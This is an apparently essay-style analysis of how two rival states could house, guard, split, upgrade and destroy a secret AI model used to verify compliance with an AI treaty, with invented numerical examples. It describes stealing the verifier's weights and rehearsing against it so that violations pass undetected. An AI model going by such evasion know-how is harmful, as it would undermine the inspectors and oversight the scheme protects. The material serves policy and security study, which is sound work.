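A public verifier can run where the data is kept, because the staff there could have downloaded it anyway. A secret verifier is harder to place. Scher and Thiergart advise keeping a model's weights in a few locations when another state will monitor its use, with security that the other state can check. Their advice concerns the models under inspection, but a government with a strong verifier would want to follow it too, and then neither state could send its weights to the other.

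### Three places to hold an inspection

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes that both sides send their secrets to a neutral, mutually verified data centre. They would build and secure it together, preferably in a country aligned with neither.

1. While the inspected party's own data centre is working, equipment that both sides have checked produces fingerprints of the data and code. Both sides keep the fingerprints.
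2. The inspected party later sends the records behind some of those fingerprints to the neutral site in encrypted form.
3. Machines at the neutral site confirm that the records match the fingerprints, so the inspected party can't send a tidied-up version.
4. The verifying side's tests, which may include its own AI systems, run on the records. Neither side sees the other's material.
5. Both sides learn the result, and the site deletes the records.

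Nothing enters or leaves the building unless both sides agree. Each side may reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device there that can store data, in case someone attacks the site. The Initiative thinks construction could begin at once, but it knows of no robust public solution to the security problems and expects mutual checking to make them harder to solve.

The parties could cut the site off from all networks and deliver encrypted files by hand, with the keys travelling separately. This would help protect a secret verifier, but the results would take longer. The inspected party might welcome some delay because its records become less sensitive with age, whereas the verifying side wants to catch a violation early. It is also unclear how two governments could monitor a building that sends out no signals. The Initiative mentions that human assessors inside could report a yes or no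 using flags visible from far away.

Baker and colleagues describe smaller "trusted clusters", in which the verifying side supplies, secures and runs the chips so that it can trust the results. The inspected side manages an outer room around the chips, where it supervises the operators, controls the cables, blocks radio waves with a metal cage if necessary, and checks that nobody walks out with a storage device.

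This division of labour suits a secret verifier quite well, since the inspected party's staff never need to touch the machines that hold the weights. But those staff surround the machines, and if the cluster is in their own country, their government can seize it by force. The Initiative warns that a host state can do this with any equipment on its territory.

In Cankaya's design, confidential records never leave the monitored data centre, even in encrypted form, so the inspection takes place in a sealed room inside it, perhaps as small as three server racks. The room holds three small clusters built from separately sourced parts. The inspected party trusts one, the verifying side trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. All three clusters receive the same records, and a verdict leaves the room only if they agree.

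That works for a public verifier, because all three clusters can run the same model. With a secret verifier, the inspected party's cluster would need its own copy of the weights to reproduce the verdicts. If only the verifying side's cluster had the model, the inspected party could still limit each verdict to one bit, but it couldn't check that the verdict was genuine. Cankaya's room therefore solves the problem of where to run the verifier only if the verifier's owner is willing to hand it over.

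### Four levels of capability

How closely the two governments have to guard a verifier depends on who would gain from running it, and that depends on how capable it is compared with public models and each government's own models. No published work sorts verifiers in this way, so the levels and judgements in the table are inferences from the evidence on theft, rehearsal and site security.

| The verifier is | A copy for each side | A neutral custodian | Control split among key holders | A jointly guarded site |
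|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stronger than public models | Suitable | Unnecessary | Useful only for approving updates | Needed only to protect the inspected party's records |
| Stronger than public models, but no stronger than either party's own | Possible if both accept rehearsal | Possible, but the custodian may want the model itself | Useful against outside thieves | The best fit |
| Stronger than one party's own | Unsuitable, because it hands the weaker party an advantage | Possible only if both parties also guard the site | Useful but not enough | Possible outside the weaker party's territory |
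| Stronger than both parties' own | Unsuitable | Unsuitable without defences against leading states | Necessary but not enough | Possible only with SL5 protection, which nobody has yet |

The table leaves out the risk that someone steals the verifier to practice deceiving it. If the two governments choose a weak verifier but rely on its secrecy, they have to guard it as though it were stronger.

When the model is public, giving each government a copy adds no theft risk and lets each rerun the other's inspections and compare the results. Once the verifier is better than public models, a second copy gives outsiders another place to steal it from.

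If both governments had copies of the verifier, they could practise deceiving it in private, so it would keep its extra ability but lose the benefit of secrecy. If the verifier is more capable than one party's own models, giving that party a copy has the same effect as a theft. Removing some of the verifier's skills first would give limited protection, because a state can probably train many of them back in.

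**A jointly guarded site** works best when the verifier is better than public models but no better than either party's own. Neither government would gain any capability by running a stolen copy, and both would want to keep it from criminals and other states. Guards from the two countries would then mostly be protecting it from the same outsiders, although each side would still have to watch for attempts by the other to rehearse against the verifier.

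The parties' interests diverge when the verifier is stronger than one party's models. The leading party won't want it on the other's territory, so the weaker party has to send its records abroad. If the leading party can have its own records inspected at home, the weaker one may well consider the treaty unfair. A neutral site would put both in the same position. The parties could also avoid the problem by using an older model that is no stronger than the weaker party's own, though its judgement would be somewhat worse.

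If the verifier is stronger than both governments' models, each government has a reason to take it and to suspect the other. The host also has a reason to seize the building. The site would then need protection against its own guards as well as outsiders.

### How realistic a neutral custodian is

When two states have agreed to inspections, they have rarely let a third party carry them out. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, covers 99 inspection mechanisms from a database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. In agreements between two states, the states inspected each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms. In agreements among more states, they did so under 53% of the mechanisms, while bodies created by the treaty carried out inspections under 26% and existing outside bodies under 21%.

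*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, gives an example from a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles. For 13 years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The paper explains that two states can manage this between themselves, but a treaty with many members would need hundreds of such arrangements. A neutral secretariat avoids that, and its findings are harder to dismiss as political.

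A treaty between only the United States and China would therefore break with precedent if it gave the verifier to a neutral custodian. But 58 out of 61 overstates the strength of that precedent, because the 99 mechanisms come from only about thirty agreements, so many of the 61 are not independent cases. The cases also cover who did the inspecting, whereas a custodian has to protect something that both sides might want to steal, which is not a problem with human inspectors.

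Outside bodies have been more prominent in disputes. Chennery and colleagues found that institutional inspectors accounted for 21% of all mechanisms but 9 of the 13 used for challenge inspections, in which one state demands a check on another. The sample is small, and these inspections were concentrated in treaties with many members. Still, two governments that wouldn't let an outsider run routine inspections might let one settle a disputed result.

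Neutral custody has a particular drawback when the verifier is strong. Few countries outside the United States and China have frontier models, so a neutral state would probably trail both parties. A verifier that offered neither party anything new could still be better than any model the neutral state had. The Initiative argues that hosting a neutral data centre gives a country little diplomatic or military power, but it makes an exception for the security of the information inside. If the verifier is strong, the security of that information matters more than how little power hosting otherwise gives.

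An international organisation might have less use for a stolen model than a state would, but it would struggle to hire the right people. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the existing nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons agency also loses experienced staff because it limits them to seven years. If the verifier's custodian had the same limit, people who knew the verifier well would regularly have to leave and look for work in the AI industry.

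Baker and colleagues also expect a third party to take longer to set up and to lack a major state's intelligence services, although inspected parties may trust it more. One compromise they mention is a national verification office that employs citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. A neutral body could also watch the cameras and seals at a site while the two parties held the verifier. This would fit past practice, in which institutional inspectors have used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states inspecting each other.

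### Splitting the key or the weights

The parties could encrypt the stored verifier and divide the key among several holders so that none could open it alone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative discusses this method for licences that unlock AI chips. If every holder must take part, any one of them can block a licence, and losing one key stops all future licences. A verifier stored this way would be just as easy to block.

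To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose each key has an independent 5% chance of being lost in a year and an independent 5% chance of being stolen.

| Scheme | Chance that losses make the verifier unusable | Chance that a thief gets enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| Five keys, all required | 23% | About 1 in 3 million |
| Three keys, any two sufficient | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The five-key scheme makes sense for a verifier whose theft would do great harm, provided that a public model can take over when a key is missing. If the verifier is only slightly better than public models, frequent interruptions would probably do more harm than a theft.

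An inspected party that holds a necessary key can block an inspection by withholding the key. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or a treaty can make the refusal itself a violation. Either rule would discourage misuse of this veto, but a state could still claim to have lost its key.

Splitting the key protects the verifier's weights only in storage. The machine has to decrypt them to run the model, and anyone who can break into the machine then no longer needs the key. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes hardware that enforces custody of the weights. It suggests that this hardware could support verification among several states by backing their commitments about where a model runs and who can use it, but calls it an incomplete solution.

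A more ambitious method splits the weights themselves. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, divide a model's layers among many participants, so that nobody ever holds all of them. An attacker might still leave and rejoin under new names, collecting different parts over time. To prevent this, the system keeps changing the weights where one part meets the next:

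(V × T) × (T⁻¹ × U) = V × U

Here V is the last block of weights in one part, U is the first block in the next, and T is a random matrix that the participants discard after use. T and its inverse cancel out, so the whole model works as before. But a part copied today won't work with one copied next week, because a different series of random matrices has altered each.

Long and colleagues tested this on models with about half a billion and one billion parameters. After 10,000 changes, the models worked essentially as well as before. Making a change every 30 seconds slowed their answers by 3%. An attacker who joined parts from different times had to retrain the result on at least 60% as much text as a new model would need.

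The method assumes that any attacker controls only a small share of the machines. Long and colleagues estimate the chance of collecting every part as

(n − 2) × (3pR)^S

where n is the number of changes, p is the attacker's share of the machines, R is the number of copies of each part, and S is the number of parts. With ten parts, one copy of each and an attacker who controls 1% of the machines, the chance after a million changes is about 6 in 10 billion. If the attacker is one of two states that each run half the machines, the formula gives a number far above 1, which means that it no longer applies.

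If the verifier's weights were split between two rival states, either could complete its copy by stealing the other half. The inspected party's records would also pass through both halves in partly processed form, so both halves would have to run at a guarded site. Splitting the weights would therefore add protection to such a site but couldn't replace it.

### The chance of theft at which a public verifier becomes the better choice

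The inequality for comparing a theft with a missed violation can be rearranged to give the highest chance of theft that a strong verifier can justify:

t* = c × (m₁ − m₂) × V / L

As before, c is the chance of cheating, V is the harm from a missed violation, and L is the harm from a theft. m₁ is now the miss rate of the public verifier, and m₂ is that of the strong verifier.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a party is certain to attempt one violation. A public verifier would miss it 25% of the time and a strong one 5% of the time. A missed violation and a theft each cause a loss of 100. The expected loss with the public verifier is 25. With the strong one it is 5, plus 100 times the chance of theft. The strong verifier is therefore better only if the chance of theft is below 20%.

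Changing only the cost of a theft moves the limit a long way.

| Cost of a theft | The strong verifier is better if the chance of theft is below |
|---|---|
| 20 | 100% |
| 50 | 40% |
| 100 | 20% |
| 200 | 10% |
| 400 | 5% |

The loss from a theft might be about 20 if both governments already had better models and the main danger was a criminal group. It might be 400 if the verifier was stronger than anything either government had. The verifiers' miss rates differ by the same amount in every row, but at the bottom of the table the governments would need a far more secure building to justify the stronger verifier.

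The calculation is generous to the strong verifier because it assumes that the verifier works equally well after a theft. If m₃ is its miss rate once a cheat has a copy, and the theft comes before the violation, the limit for a certain attempt becomes

t* = (m₁ − m₂) × V / (L + (m₃ − m₂) × V)

If the governments notice the theft and switch to the public verifier, m₃ is 25%, and the original limit of 20% falls to about 17%. If they don't notice, and rehearsal raises the miss rate to 65%, the limit falls to 12.5%. Detecting a theft therefore helps considerably, even when nobody can recover the weights.

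All the probabilities have to cover the same period. A site with a 10% chance of theft each year has a 27% chance over three years, so it would fail the original test if the parties expected only one attempted violation in that time. Cankaya's deterrence rule assumes that a state which wants to keep its cheating secret will hold back when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If a public verifier that catches 75% of violations already meets that condition, a stronger one would add little.

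### How a verifier changes level

A verifier's capability relative to other models can fall while its weights stay the same, because other models improve. In the earlier invented example, the verifier scores 170 and the two parties' best models score 174 and 166. If the best public model scores 163 and other models gain 14 points a year, the weaker party catches up with the verifier in about three and a half months and public models in six. By July, a verifier that needed a neutral site in January would be little better than a model anyone could download for free.

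A treaty that cut progress to 3.5 points a year would lengthen those times to almost 14 months and two years. The verifier would need guarding for longer, but it would also stay adequate for its work longer and need fewer upgrades.

An upgrade can raise the verifier's level again. After six months at the original pace, the parties' models would score 181 and 173, and the best public model would score 170. A new verifier at 172 would be stronger than public models but weaker than both parties' models. A verifier at 175 would again be stronger than the weaker party's model, so it would need a different custody arrangement from one at 172.

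The two governments may not agree on which level applies, because neither knows how capable the other's best private model is. They could compare scores inside a sealed machine that reported only whether each party's model beat the verifier, as in Yao's millionaires' problem. A state can't easily exaggerate its capability, because it has to produce a model that earns the score. But it could submit a weaker model than its best, perhaps to insist on stricter custody.

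### Review, retirement and destruction

Inspection rules for AI will need to change more often than those for most weapons. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical weapons protocols of 1997 still largely hold because the weapons have hardly changed, while AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have a technical body decide how to verify chip use and update the methods. The body could also treat sites differently according to how likely they are to be used for AI and how sensitive they are for national security. A similar body could decide where a verifier should be kept.

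Baker and colleagues give another reason for regular review. Violations become easier as factories produce more and better chips and researchers find more efficient methods. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement can hold back a given capability for ever, so they would use verification to watch the newest capabilities while governments prepare defences. Once a capability has spread widely, a verifier that looks for it may no longer be worth guarding.

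None of these sources proposes rules for the verifier itself. A treaty could include terms such as these:

- The parties review the verifier's level every three months, and also whenever a new public model scores higher or either side suspects a theft.
- Before an upgrade that would raise the level, the stricter site has to be ready. After a fall in level, the parties may agree to lighter custody.
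- The old and new verifiers judge the same sample of records before the old one retires, and the parties investigate any verdicts that differ.
- A public verifier takes over if someone steals or erases the secret one, so that destroying it doesn't buy a cheat a period without inspections.
- The inspected party keeps its old records in a form that later verifiers can read.

The last term has a precedent in START I, an American-Soviet treaty on nuclear weapons. According to the notes to the draft agreement, the parties shared almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, and had to provide any playback equipment and formatting information the other side needed to interpret the data.

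Once public models have caught up with a retired verifier, the parties could publish it. Outsiders could then rerun old inspections and look for errors. But publication would also reveal the verifier's design, and a cheat could practise on it before facing a similar successor. The parties could avoid this by instead keeping one encrypted copy for disputes about past verdicts, as long as they kept guarding it.

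If the states preferred to destroy the verifier, they would want proof that its weights were gone. Cankaya describes a method that fills a machine's memory and drives with random data, then requests pieces of it at unpredictable moments. A machine that returns the right data quickly enough has no room left for a set of weights. He expects this to take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their built-in drives. Experiments are at an early stage, and researchers don't yet know whether a cheat could keep the weights in storage that the method can't erase.

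Wiping a machine does not prove that no copies exist elsewhere. If every stored copy is encrypted and all the keys are needed to open it, the parties can also destroy the keys. If one holder destroys the only copy of its key, all the encrypted weights become useless, even if the others secretly keep theirs. A thief who copied the decrypted weights while the verifier was running would still have them.
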